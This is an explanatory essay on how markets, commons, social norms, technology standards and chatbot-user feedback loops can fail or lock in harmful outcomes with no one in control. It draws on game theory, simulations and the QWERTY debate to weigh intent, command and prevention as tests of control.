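# Can large systems fail catastrophically with no one in control?

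## What it means for no one to be in control

Markets, power grids, fisheries and states consist of many people and organisations, each doing its own job, and they mostly work without anyone running the whole. Some also fail with no one in control, as when a fishery collapses or a panic spreads through the banks and investigators cannot find anyone who wanted it, ordered it or could have stopped it alone. Economists, sociologists and engineers have long studied such failures under various names, and researchers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have taken up the subject more recently.

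Whether a system can fail catastrophically with nobody in control is a separate question from whether an intelligent agent inside it would necessarily step in to prevent the failure, though the two are often confused. An agent may have the power to stop a disaster and not use it, and in some systems no member has that power, however intelligent. Examples of uncontrolled failure therefore don't settle what a more capable member would have done, although they are evidence against the claim that such a member would necessarily step in.

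An agent is anything that has aims and chooses actions to serve them, including people, firms, states and AI systems. A controller is an agent that directs the parts of a system or could change the system's outcome by acting alone. By this definition, a dam-keeper who sleeps through a flood is still a controller. Structure means the rules, incentives, roles and connections that determine which choices people have and what they give up by making each one. A failure is catastrophic when it causes a very large loss of a system's main function that is hard or impossible to reverse.

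### Three tests and a dirty lake

In an example adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a few hundred households live around a lake. Each can dump its rubbish in the water or drive it to a landfill, which is less convenient. One more bag makes no noticeable difference, so most households use the lake. After some years the lake stinks and the fish are dead.

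Three tests help establish whether anyone was in control. The intent test is whether anyone intended the failure. The households dumped rubbish in the lake to save themselves a drive to the landfill, and none of them wanted the lake to die. The command test is whether anyone directed the parts, and nobody told the households where to put their rubbish. The prevention test is whether any single actor could have prevented the outcome. No household could have, because the lake would have been about as foul if only one had switched to the landfill.

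The prevention test is the hardest of these to apply, because the answer depends on who else is around. If the village has a council that can fine people for dumping waste, the council is in control, even if it never gave an order and would have hated the result. An evenly divided council, though, may be as helpless as the households. A resident who could have called a meeting could not have prevented the harm alone, because her remedy would have worked only if the others came and kept to what they agreed. Being able to cause the harm alone also doesn't mean being able to prevent it alone. In a lake so small that one household's waste would spoil it, any household could ruin the water, but keeping it clean would require every household not to dump.

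The dead lake is a case of emergence, a pattern in the whole that arises from the interaction of the parts without any of them planning it. It can also become a case of lock-in, a state that persists because it is hard for each participant to leave. Suppose the landfill closes because too few households use it. Most households might then prefer the old arrangement, but each would have to drive much farther to reach another landfill, so the dumping continues.

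None of this clears the households of blame. A comment on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post by Jess Whittlestone and a colleague, lists the degrees of fault that lawyers distinguish. The most serious is plain intent, followed by oblique intent (knowing of a side effect and going ahead), recklessness (knowing there is a chance of it), negligence (not knowing, but being in a position where one should) and accident (where nobody could have expected the person to know). A villager who understood what the rubbish was doing is near the top of that list, at least for their own share of the damage. So several hundred people can be at fault even though no one controls the lake. How to divide the blame among so many people is a further, much disputed problem.

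### Two games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, explains exactly why the households get stuck. Its best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, given here with the prison terms from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry. The police hold two people for an armed robbery but can prove only the theft of the getaway car. They offer each the chance to confess and implicate the other.

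| | B stays silent | B confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | 2 years each | A gets 10 years, B goes free |
| **A confesses** | A goes free, B gets 10 years | 5 years each |

If B stays silent, A does better by confessing (freedom instead of two years). If B confesses, A still does better by confessing (five years instead of ten). The same is true for B, so both confess and serve five years, when they would have served two if both had stayed silent. Any two-person choice has this form if each player ranks the outcomes *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*, where *T* is the reward for being the only one to defect, *R* the reward when both cooperate, *P* the result when both defect and *S* the result for the only cooperator. Letting the prisoners talk beforehand would not help, because a prisoner who trusts the other to keep a promise of silence gains by breaking his own, and the game has no penalty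 for doing so.

Mutual confession is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no participant gains by changing only their own choice. If both prisoners stay silent, either could do better by confessing, so mutual silence is not an equilibrium.

The overgrazed common is the many-player form. *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) describes a pasture open to all, where each herdsman weighs the gain from adding one more animal. He keeps all the proceeds, which Hardin put at nearly +1, but shares the damage from the extra grazing with every other herdsman, so he bears only a fraction of −1. Each herdsman therefore adds animals, and the pasture is overgrazed.

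Suppose an added animal does damage worth *h* times its own value, and *n* herdsmen share the damage equally. The owner bears *h*/*n* of the animal's value, so he gains as long as *h* is smaller than *n*, while the group loses as soon as *h* is greater than 1. With a hundred herdsmen, an owner still gains by adding an animal that destroys grass worth fifty times its own value. Restraint by others does not solve the problem and can make it worse, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, because a pasture that the neighbours have spared is a better place to put a cow.

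Hardin described each man as "locked into a system" and saw the same logic in ocean fishing and pollution. His remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as taxes and parking fines. He may have underestimated what people can manage without coercion. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom (2009) reported that just letting the users of a shared resource talk to one another reduces overharvesting, contrary to the theory's prediction.

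The coordination game differs in one important respect. It is usually described as a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag if both try, but either can catch a hare alone. The numbers are payoffs, with A's listed first, and higher is better.

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The game has two equilibria, both hunting stag and both hunting hare, because in either case neither hunter gains by switching alone. Both would prefer the stag equilibrium, but they can stay at hare because each doubts that the other will switch. Hunting stag has an expected payoff of 4 times the chance that the partner turns up, which beats a certain 3 only if that chance is above three in four. Coordination is harder in larger groups. If ten partners must all turn up, and each decides independently, each has to be about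 97 per cent reliable before joining them is worth the risk.

A coordination failure is an outcome that participants fail to leave together, even though they would all prefer another one within reach. Two hunters who chase hares separately when they could catch a stag together are in one, and so are two prisoners who have both confessed when both would be better off silent. Once the hunters cooperate on the stag, neither has a reason to go back to hares. But prisoners who agree to stay silent each have an immediate reason to confess, so they need something more to keep the agreement, such as a penalty, a continuing relationship or some concern for each other.

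Intelligence alone does not get the players out of this kind of trap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with soldiers waiting for an attack. Each one reasons that if the line is going to hold, it will probably hold without him, and that if it is going to break, he will die for nothing by staying, so he should run either way. Each can also work out that the others are thinking the same, which makes running more urgent. An army of brave men who would all have preferred to stand and fight together could therefore flee before the enemy moved, while soldiers less able to reason this through might have held the line. Armies knew about this problem and for most of history executed deserters, which made running more dangerous. An agent that can change the structure of the game in this way has an option that is missing from the original payoff table. Whether a particular agent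 has that option is a matter of fact that can't be worked out from the game itself.

### A short history of the idea

The Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson wrote in 1767 that nations stumble upon institutions that result from human action but not from human design. Two centuries later the economist Friedrich Hayek used this idea as the title of an essay. He was thinking of institutions such as prices, language and customary law, which nobody planned and which he thought worked better than anything a planner could replace them with. *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, a 1936 paper by the American sociologist Robert Merton, deals with less fortunate cases. It lists reasons why deliberate acts have results that the actor did not foresee, including ignorance, error and a desire for the immediate result so strong that the actor does not consider other effects.

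Lack of foresight is only part of the problem. Hardin's herdsmen can see that the pasture will be grazed bare, but each still gains by adding a cow. In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay that became a standard reference in online discussion of these problems, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander asked who perpetuates a system that everyone hates. His answer was "Moloch", an ancient god of child sacrifice, whose name he borrowed from an Allen Ginsberg poem to stand for bad incentives. He personified the incentives to emphasize how little of an agent is behind them. In a "multipolar trap", his term for these situations, several parties compete for one thing, and any of them can get ahead by sacrificing something else they value, until all of them have sacrificed it and nobody is ahead.

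As in the lake example, people who act under bad incentives still act, often knowing what will come of it, so they can still be at fault. One reader, commenting on a forum page about Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch*, took from the essay that much of what is wrong with the world is "the fault of no one", but that does not follow.

A different objection, published on the blog Nintil, is that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are entirely selfish. If they are only 95 per cent selfish, niceness can win. The reply discusses two of Alexander's examples, which are very different from each other.

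The first is an imaginary society with two rules. Everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must kill any person who breaks a rule, speaks against one or fails to enforce one. All the citizens hate this, but they obey because they expect the others to. Nintil answers that people would talk to their families. Someone says over dinner that the system is nonsense, and the relatives agree and don't kill anyone. They talk to friends they trust, and after enough of these conversations people stop obeying. This seems right for this society, because it is a coordination game. Once enough people know that the others want to stop, they can all stop without anyone having to enforce the change.

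The other example is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each earning $1,000 a month. Waste from any one farm costs every farm $1 a month, so if all of them pollute, none makes a profit. A filter costs $300 a month. If everyone runs one, each farm earns $700, but an owner who then switches it off earns $999 while the rest drop to $699. Whatever the other owners do, running a filter leaves an owner $299 worse off and the other 999 farms a combined $999 better off. If the owners are slightly altruistic and value a neighbour's dollar at five cents, the neighbours' gain is worth about $50 to each owner, which is less than the $299 loss, so the filters stay off. An owner would have to value a neighbour's dollar at about thirty cents for running a filter to be worthwhile.

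So a little altruism is not enough to save this lake. Nintil has stronger arguments than the percentage, however. Most dealings between people are repeated, so cheating today has consequences later, and even real prisoners often cooperate where the theory predicts they will confess. Ostrom's finding about communication supports the same conclusion. The reply shows that people may have ways out of a trap that a model leaves out, and that one has to check for them before calling any real situation hopeless.

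### Structure as a source of AI risk

Writers on AI used to sort its dangers into misuse, where someone uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, who both worked on AI governance, argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that this division leaves out a great deal. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm and to one agent, a malicious user or a careless engineer, who could have prevented it by behaving better. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assumed instead that in many situations the level of risk would stay about the same if one agent behaved differently. This states the prevention test as a general expectation. They compared such situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope got so steep than what set off the slide.

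AI can also change the structure. If better data analysis let one state find another's hidden missiles and submarines, both would feel pressure to strike early in a crisis, even if both were defensively minded and every machine worked as intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered this as an illustration and left open how plausible it is. They compared it with a disputed account of 1914, in which tightly interlocking railway timetables forced governments to decide quickly whether to mobilise fully or not at all.

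Structure can also shape what people do with AI. One example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the collision, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive system would look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

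The tests give different results for the Uber crash. Nobody intended a death, but the engineers, or whoever could overrule them, could have left the brake on, so somebody was in control by the prevention test. A commenter on the post by Whittlestone and her colleague objected to describing the crash as simply an accident, arguing that the engineers had in effect put appearances ahead of safety. The explanation can include both bad incentives and an identifiable person who gave in to them.

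Whittlestone and her colleague therefore treat structure as a way of looking at any risk, and warn against treating it as a third category alongside misuse and accident. On that view, one can ask how much a given risk would fall if the incentives changed, but it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. They add that the avalanche idea is essentially what AI researcher Andrew Critch calls a robust agent-agnostic process, one that continues no matter which agents carry out its parts.

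### Reading purposes off results

People who meet a bad outcome often infer that somebody wanted it. A 2025 argument over a slogan shows how this inference works and where it fails. The slogan, "the purpose of a system is what it does", comes from Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who was tired of organisations defending themselves by citing their good intentions. Dash (2024), in *Systems*, interpreted it strongly, arguing that we should start by assuming a system is designed to produce exactly the results it does. The blogger nelhage (2025) read it more mildly, as a warning against reducing many entangled causes to one simple chain.

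Alexander criticized the slogan in April 2025 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. If it were true, he wrote, the purpose of a cancer hospital would be to cure two-thirds of its patients, and the purpose of the New York buses would be to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide. The hospital tries to cure everyone but falls short because cancer is hard to cure, and the buses' emissions are a side effect of carrying passengers.

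Aashish Reddy's *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes What It Does* defends a narrower version of the slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does" (POSIWID). Reddy argues that goals belong to people and purposes to systems, much as the purpose of a bird's wing is flight although nobody designed it. He finds the slogan misleading where the problem is hard, as with cancer, but helpful where the incentives inside an organisation reliably produce the result, as when a civil service that professes innovation rewards caution. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* grants that perverse incentives can defeat an organisation's goal, so the disagreement is largely over the word "purpose". Readers may still mistake a purpose in Reddy's sense for evidence that someone intended the result. A system can have such a purpose and still pass the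 intent test, with nobody aiming at the result.

Better evidence of intent comes from what people would do if they had the choice. One of Alexander's commenters, Leah Libresco Sargeant, proposed asking whether the system would happily switch to doing the good without the bad. A hospital would accept a cheap way to cure more patients, and would think it absurd to bring its cure rate back down to two-thirds. Alexander replied that the test is useful but that "the system" may have no single answer. The question therefore has to be put to each agent separately. If asked whether a charity would help the poor just as well without paying its chief executive, the donors would say yes and the chief executive would say no.

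Alexander did something like this when another commenter brought up homelessness in San Francisco. As he understands it (he gives no figures), some groups there build shelters, while others defend homeless people's right not to be forced into them. Each group does more or less what it says it does, but together they prolong the problem. Someone who treats them all as one system and infers its purpose from the result will look for a person who wants people on the streets, but by Alexander's account nobody in either camp wants that.

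## Models of harmful arrangements that hold themselves in place

An arrangement can harm everyone in it and still last for years because its members keep it going. Game theorists, sociologists and economists have built small models of how this happens. In some, people punish anyone who tries to improve things. In others, people enforce a rule that most of them privately dislike, or newcomers follow earlier choices because that is easiest. The models are simple enough to work through by hand, so readers can see what each result depends on.

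### Mutual punishment

Players who repeat a prisoner's dilemma can react to what happened in earlier rounds. Suppose two players face the same dilemma repeatedly with no known end, and each cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. A player who defects gains once but does worse in every later round, so players who care enough about the future keep cooperating.

The same kind of threat can hold a bad outcome in place. The general result is the folk theorem, which *Emergence of Locally Suboptimal Behavior in Finitely Repeated Games* (2023) states for endlessly repeated games whose players discount the future only a little. Such a game has an equilibrium for every set of average payoffs that is feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are feasible when some mix of the game's outcomes would produce them, and individually rational when each player gets at least what they could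 secure alone if all the others did their worst. These conditions are weak enough that outcomes every player hates can meet them.

The forum post *Explaining "Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems"* uses a thought experiment about a thermostat to show how bad the outcome can be. A hundred players share a room, and each sets a dial between 30 and 100. The room's temperature in degrees Celsius is the average of the dials, and everyone wants it as low as possible. If they play only one round, everyone picks 30, because turning down your own dial always cools the room.

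Now suppose the game repeats forever and everyone follows the same rule. They all set their dials to 99. If anyone goes lower than the rule allows, everyone sets 100 in the next round, then returns to 99.

| Dials | Temperature |
|---|---|
| All at 99 | 99.00 |
| One at 30, the rest at 99 | 98.31 |
| One at 30, the rest at 100 | 99.30 |
| All at 100 | 100.00 |
| Two at 30, the rest at 100 | 98.60 |

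A player who turns her dial down to 30 makes the room 0.69 of a degree cooler in that round. If she then joins the punishment, the next round is a full degree hotter than it would have been. If she stays at 30, the others keep punishing and the room stays at 99.30, which is 0.30 of a degree hotter each round than if she had left her dial alone. By the third round of punishment, the added heat outweighs the initial cooling. Either way, a patient player is better off leaving her dial at 99.

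The others would punish her, even though she did them a favour and the punishment heats the room for them too, because refusing to punish also breaks the rule. A player who sets 30 during a punishment round makes that round 0.70 degrees cooler, but she causes another round at 100 when the room would otherwise have gone back to 99. If she values the next round at 70 per cent or more of the present one, she does at least as well by punishing.

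The forum post uses a harsher rule, under which a single deviation leads everyone to set 100 for ever. As one of its readers noticed, this is a weaker deterrent than one round of punishment, because once the room is permanently at 100, the punishers have nothing more to fear and each would gain by turning down the dial. Game theorists call an equilibrium subgame perfect if the players would still want to carry out its threats when the time came. Only the one-round punishment meets that standard. Even those threats would fail if the players knew which round was the last. Everyone would choose 30 in that round, so punishing in the round before would achieve nothing, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

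No single player can cool this room for long, so by the prevention test nobody controls it, but any two players could cool it together. If both hold their dials at 30, the temperature is 98.60 even while the others punish them, which is better than the 99 they started with. An equilibrium only rules out gains from changing alone, so two players who could talk privately would have reason to break this one. Milder versions are harder to escape. If the rule held the room at 80 degrees, with the same punishment, 29 players would have to act together to come out ahead while the others punished them.

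Many readers of the thought experiment objected that nobody would start at 99. Its author more or less agreed, and left the question of how such a rule could arise to sociology and behavioural economics. One commenter suggested that the rule might have arisen when the room was freezing, so that high settings helped everyone and people had good reason to punish low ones. Conditions could then have slowly changed while a taboo on discussing the rule kept it in place.

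Another commenter ran a simulation in which each agent followed one of four strategies: always choosing 30, always choosing 100, following the punishing rule, or choosing at random. At each step an agent kept its strategy with probability 7/8 and otherwise picked again, favoring strategies that had earned more. In all ten runs every agent ended up at 30 within 10,000 steps. Because the agents began with randomly chosen strategies, the runs show that these learners don't fall into the trap, but not whether they would get out of it if they all started there. When someone asked about that case, the programmer replied with the line of code to change but gave no result.

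Learners may not always escape a harmful arrangement. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) deals with learners who judge a strategy by its immediate payoff. In games with several equilibria, such learners can settle on an inefficient one even when more profitable ones are available, because once two of them reach any equilibrium, neither can gain immediately by changing strategy.

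An equilibrium can exist without being likely. The folk theorem allows equilibria with the room at 31 degrees and at 99, but it doesn't give the probability of either. Pemantle's *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* lists questions that equilibrium theory leaves open, including which equilibrium people will play, how they will reach it, and whether they will play one at all.

*Folk Theorems for Social Learning* (2026) shows that a group can reach very different outcomes even when no one's actions directly affect anyone else's payoff. Each player holds some private information and learns more by watching what the others do. In a bad equilibrium, players hold back from acting on what they know because doing so would delay the moment when the others reveal what they know. The model also has a good equilibrium, with payoffs close to what the players would get if they pooled all their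 information.

### Enforcing a rule that almost nobody believes in

The thermostat example starts with everyone already committed to punishing. Centola, Willer and Macy (2005), in *The Emperor's Dilemma*, modelled how a population in which nobody enforces anything could reach a similar state. The title refers to Hans Christian Andersen's story of the emperor's new clothes, in which a whole town praises a robe that no one can see.

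Fear of punishment can explain why people obey a norm they dislike. Centola and his colleagues wanted to explain why people would also enforce it on others. They argued that obedience alone looks suspicious. True believers despise people who conform only to fit in, so anyone who is faking worries about being found out, and scolding others is an easy way to look sincere. Psychologists have found that people overestimate how easily others can read their inner states, which would make the worry worse. Witch hunts fit the pattern, since accusing a neighbour was a good way to avoid being accused. Laboratory experiments have since tested parts of this explanation.

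The model has 1,000 agents on a grid, each with eight neighbours. A few are true believers, who always comply with the norm. The rest are disbelievers, who oppose it with varying conviction, measured by a number *S* spread evenly between 0 and 0.38. At the start, everyone acts on their real beliefs and nobody pressures anyone.

The pressure on a disbeliever is the share of neighbours enforcing the norm minus the share enforcing the opposite. If the pressure is greater than *S*, the disbeliever complies. Enforcing the norm takes more effort, so the model raises the threshold for it by 0.125, equal to one neighbour in eight. A disbeliever starts to enforce only if the pressure is greater than *S* + 0.125.

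| Net neighbours enforcing the norm, out of eight | Disbelievers who comply | Disbelievers who also enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about a third | none |
| 2 | about two-thirds | about a third |
| 3 | nearly 99% | about two-thirds |
| 4 | all | nearly 99% |

People who enforce what they really believe follow a different rule, enforcing only when enough of their neighbours behave in a way they object to. A true believer therefore enforces the norm hard when surrounded by people who break it, and stops when they comply. Disbelievers can push back in the same way, by urging others to break the norm.

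Three true believers placed side by side start to enforce the norm because almost everyone around them is deviating from it. Some disbelievers border all three, and about two-thirds of people in that position will give in and enforce the norm themselves. People further out then have three or more enforcing neighbours and give in too, so the pressure spreads across the grid. Eventually nearly everyone complies, and the believers stop enforcing because they see nothing left to correct. If the believers were removed at that point, the disbelievers would go on enforcing the norm on each other.

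Five believers among 1,000 were enough to spread the norm if they lived close together, but not if they were scattered at random. A lone believer puts a pressure of 0.125 on each neighbour, which makes about a third of them comply but is too weak to make any of them enforce the norm, so it spreads no further.

The cascade also fails if everyone can see everyone else. Five enforcers in a crowd of 1,000 exert a pressure of about half a per cent, far below what even the weakest disbeliever needs before joining in. Universal enforcement is still an equilibrium in this crowd, since nobody would want to be the only deviant among 999 enforcers, but the crowd can't reach it from a normal starting point. A cascade started only when believers made up about a third of the population, which is too much support for the norm to count as unpopular.

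Adding more believers can reduce compliance. When they make up 90 per cent of a fully connected population, they see almost everyone obeying and don't bother to enforce, so the remaining disbelievers are free to deviate. Similarly, when many believers are scattered across the grid, pockets of dissent survive because the people around them are too content to enforce. Five believers can therefore sometimes produce widespread obedience when 500 cannot. The effect disappears if all the believers live in one block, because those on its edge always have deviant neighbours who prompt them to enforce.

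Sincere converts also undermine the norm. In one version of the model, disbelievers who had enforced the norm for long enough came to believe in it, beginning with the least stubborn. Converts no longer had any disbelief to hide, so they stopped enforcing the norm to prove their sincerity, and the pressure on everyone else fell. In a typical run, everyone except the original believers was enforcing the norm by step 80, but support collapsed at about step 560, and 40 steps later two-thirds of the agents were refusing to comply.

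Long-distance ties hinder the spread of the norm in this model, though they usually help rumours and diseases to spread. On the regular grid, two agents who are two steps apart can have three neighbours in common, and if those three enforce the norm, they can carry it from one neighbourhood to the next. Replacing some local ties with random distant ones can leave only one shared neighbour, and one enforcer is never enough to create another. When Centola and his colleagues rewired more than about 1 per cent of ties, cascades became smaller and rarer, and above 10 per cent they stopped altogether. The distant contacts also give people a better sample of what the whole population is doing, and the norm spreads only as long as people mistake their own neighbourhood for the population.

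Whether anyone is in control depends on the version. The standard version does not clearly pass the intent test because the true believers want the norm to spread, although they would hate the resulting hypocrisy. In another version, agents waver at random instead of following strict thresholds, and cascades can start without any true believers. In both versions, no single person can end enforcement once it is general. Cascades still happened when the researchers added as many unshakeable disbelievers as there were true believers.

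The main weakness is that the mechanism is hard to observe in real life, because researchers, like neighbours, can't tell someone who fakes belief well from a real believer. Centola and his colleagues accept that a simulation is as much a fairy tale as Andersen's, only more consistent, and they knew of no studies that clearly favoured their mechanism over simpler ones. For instance, people might obey because they wrongly expect others to punish them, in which case one open dissenter, like the child who laughs at the emperor, would be enough to end the obedience.

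They cite a study of five vegetarian housing co-operatives that counts against the model's picture of local life. Close contact gave members a more accurate idea of what others thought, because people admitted to their friends that they broke the rules. Nintil expected this kind of conversation over dinner to bring down Alexander's society of electric shocks. Much of the model's pessimistic results come from assuming that neighbours see each other's behaviour but never confide in one another.

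### When early choices decide later ones

People can also get stuck without any punishment, if each choice makes the same choice more attractive to the next person. The encyclopedia article *path dependence* gives the example of railways, which gain more from using a track gauge when more of the connecting lines use it. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption.

The simplest model of such a process is the Pólya urn, which *History Matters* describes. An urn starts with one blue ball and one red. You draw a ball at random, put it back and add another of the same colour. If the first draw is blue, the chance of blue on the second rises to two in three. If the first three are all blue, the chance on the fourth is four in five. Later draws matter much less, since one extra ball hardly changes an urn that already holds a thousand. The share of blue eventually settles, but before the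 first draw every possible long-run share is equally likely. Two urns that start out identical can therefore end up very different, mostly because of the first few draws.

In the basic urn neither colour takes over completely, because the feedback is too weak. In *Balls and Bins Models with Feedback*, Drinea, Frieze and Mitzenmacher studied processes in which the chance of adding a ball of a given colour is proportional to the number of balls of that colour raised to a power *p*. With *p* = 1 this is the Pólya urn. If an urn holds two blue balls and one red, the chance that the next ball added is blue is two in three with *p* = 1 and four in five with *p* = 2. For any *p* above 1, the process tends towards monopoly by one colour.

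*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, by the economist Brian Arthur (1983), replaced the balls with people making sensible decisions. Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Half of the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each buyer chooses whichever technology is worth more to them when they arrive and keeps it.

Suppose buyers choose between two technologies, A and B. Each is worth 12 to people who prefer it and 3 to everyone else, plus 2 for every earlier buyer. When A is four buyers ahead, someone who prefers B still chooses B, because A's lead is worth only 8 and the difference in taste is worth 9. When A is five ahead, its lead is worth 10, so that person chooses A. From then on everyone chooses A, and its lead keeps growing. The same happens with B if it gets five ahead first.

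Until that happens, A's lead is equally likely to go up or down by one with each arrival. One technology is certain to win eventually, and with these numbers it takes 25 buyers on average. Each starts with an even chance, but if the first two buyers both prefer A, its chance rises to 70 per cent. Someone who knew every buyer's tastes but not the order of arrival could predict that one technology would win, but not which one. With constant or diminishing returns, the two technologies end up with equal shares and the order of arrival stops mattering.

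The worse technology can win even if every buyer is rational and has the same tastes. Suppose A is worth 10 to its first buyer and gains 1 with each further buyer, while B starts at 8 and gains 3. The first buyer takes A. The second also takes A, because A is now worth 11 and B is still worth 8, and so does everyone after that. The eleventh buyer gets 20 from A, but would have got 38 from B if everyone had chosen B.

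The prevention test implies, oddly, that the first buyer was in control without knowing it. That buyer could have changed the whole outcome by giving up 2 units, because the second would then have found B worth 11 and A only 10. By the eleventh purchase, choosing B means giving up 12 units and would not lead anyone else to choose it. As Arthur pointed out, a small subsidy also has no effect at that stage. The subsidy needed grows with every sale.

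The model leaves out some obvious ways out of lock-in. Arthur assumed that no one owns the technologies, so no firm can sell B cheaply at first to attract users. Buyers can't wait, and their payoffs don't depend on what later buyers do. He also noted that the two technologies can share the market if the gains from further adoption eventually run out.

### The keyboard dispute

The best-known real example of this kind of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the economic historian Paul David (1985) traced its layout to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The machine's metal arms jammed if the typist struck them in quick succession, and Sholes spent years rearranging the letters to reduce the problem. The gunmaker Remington took over production in 1873 and finished the layout.

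QWERTY's lead was small at the beginning of the 1880s, when the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters. Better mechanisms were already making the original reason for the layout obsolete. A rival layout, the Ideal keyboard, had a main row of ten letters that could spell over 70 per cent of English words. Even so, manufacturers were moving to QWERTY by the mid-1890s.

David's explanation begins with touch typing, which was introduced in the late 1880s and taught on Remington's QWERTY layout. Offices needed typists who knew the layout of their machines, and typists needed to know the layout that offices used, so each new QWERTY machine made QWERTY training more worthwhile, and each newly trained typist made the machines more useful. Manufacturers could also rearrange the keys cheaply, whereas trained typists could not easily relearn them, so manufacturers adapted the machines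 to the typists. David concluded that the industry had standardised too early on "the wrong system".

That conclusion holds only if a better system was available. David's candidate was the layout that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s as showing that retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. The Library of Congress (2023) says the Navy reported a gain in output of about 74 per cent, but adds that a federal trial in 1956 ended within months and the government kept QWERTY.

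*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) reexamined the typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. The Navy study is weak evidence because its two groups of typists were not comparable and the Navy measured them differently. It compared the Dvorak group's speed on the first day of training with its speed on the last. For the QWERTY group, it compared the average over the first four days with the average over the last four, which makes that group's improvement look smaller.

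The ten-day figure is also hard to reconcile with what employers did. David argued that a firm has little reason to pay for skills that a typist can take to another job. This would explain why firms don't fund long courses, but a firm that recovered its costs in ten days would still profit even if its typists left after a year. It seems more likely that the gain was much smaller than the Navy reported than that a great many employers overlooked an easy profit.

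In a later paper, *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis separated several claims that people tend to confuse. An early choice may shape later ones without causing any loss, as when someone parts their hair on the left for life because they happened to start that way. A choice may also look bad in hindsight even though nobody could have known better at the time. Neither case shows that a market has failed. Showing that requires a better alternative that people knew about and could feasibly have reached, given the cost of getting everyone to switch. If arranging the switch would cost more than it gained, it is not a mistake to keep the existing arrangement.

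Liebowitz and Margolis used video recorders as a second test. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a guide to the model, treats both QWERTY and the VHS tape format as inferior technologies that won, but Liebowitz and Margolis deny that VHS was notably worse than its rival Beta. Kay's *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY* (2013) supports them on QWERTY. It found that the layout and its French and German relatives were efficient solutions to the technical problems of their time. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) reports that none of the laboratory markets Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan set up in 2009 stayed with an inferior product.

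Liebowitz and Margolis have the stronger case on the keyboard, since nobody has shown a loss large enough to justify calling QWERTY a mistake. The keyboard is also a poor example of catastrophe, because even on David's account the harm was slow typing. Liebowitz and Margolis's broader argument is less secure. They expect people who are losing out to look for a better arrangement, and they say that only restrictive assumptions about prices, institutions or foresight prevent this. Markets can often get round those restrictions, because a firm that owns the better product can profit from organising the switch. Nobody owns a social norm or a fishery in the same way, so nobody has the same incentive to organise a change.

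### Feedback between chatbots and their users

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) applied similar reasoning to a model of beliefs. Chatbots learn from what people write, and people learn from chatbots. The paper suggests that this loop could entrench false beliefs in a whole population, because each side mistakes the other for an independent source.

In the model, a chatbot and a group of users try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each user takes repeated measurements, which contain random errors but would lead to the right answer if the user simply averaged them. Users also consult the chatbot, whose estimate blends all the users' current beliefs. They don't realise that this blend already includes their own earlier opinion, so they count the same evidence twice. The chatbot then learns from their inflated confidence and passes it back to everyone.

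The outcome depends on how much the chatbot and its users trust each other. Let λ₁ be the weight the chatbot gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the chatbot's. If one user becomes more confident, the chatbot's confidence rises by λ₁ times as much, and this raises the confidence of each of the *N* − 1 users by λ₂ times that amount, where *N* is the population including the chatbot. Each round therefore multiplies the extra confidence by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this number is 1 or less, everyone eventually finds the true value. If it is greater than 1, confidence grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates only at a steady rate, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer that reflects its early errors. With 100 users, this happens if both weights are slightly above 0.1.

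Qiu and colleagues note that having many users doesn't automatically push a population over the threshold, because people may give less weight to a source that pools millions of opinions than to a talk with a few friends. Fact-checking, and abilities that a chatbot acquires independently of human opinion, also help keep it below the threshold. This trap may also have a controller. If one company runs the chatbot that everybody uses, the company can reduce λ₁ until the loop dies out, which makes it a controller by the prevention test whether or not it knows about the problem. With many competing chatbots, no company could be sure of doing this alone.

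The researchers also ran a simulation in which a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people with opinions on four subjects, including population decline. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an authority that, unknown to them, was summarising their own views. On all four subjects, their opinions converged near one end of the scale. But they received no new outside evidence, and the researchers told them how far to trust the authority. They were also all copies of one model, so some of the agreement may have come from that model's biases.

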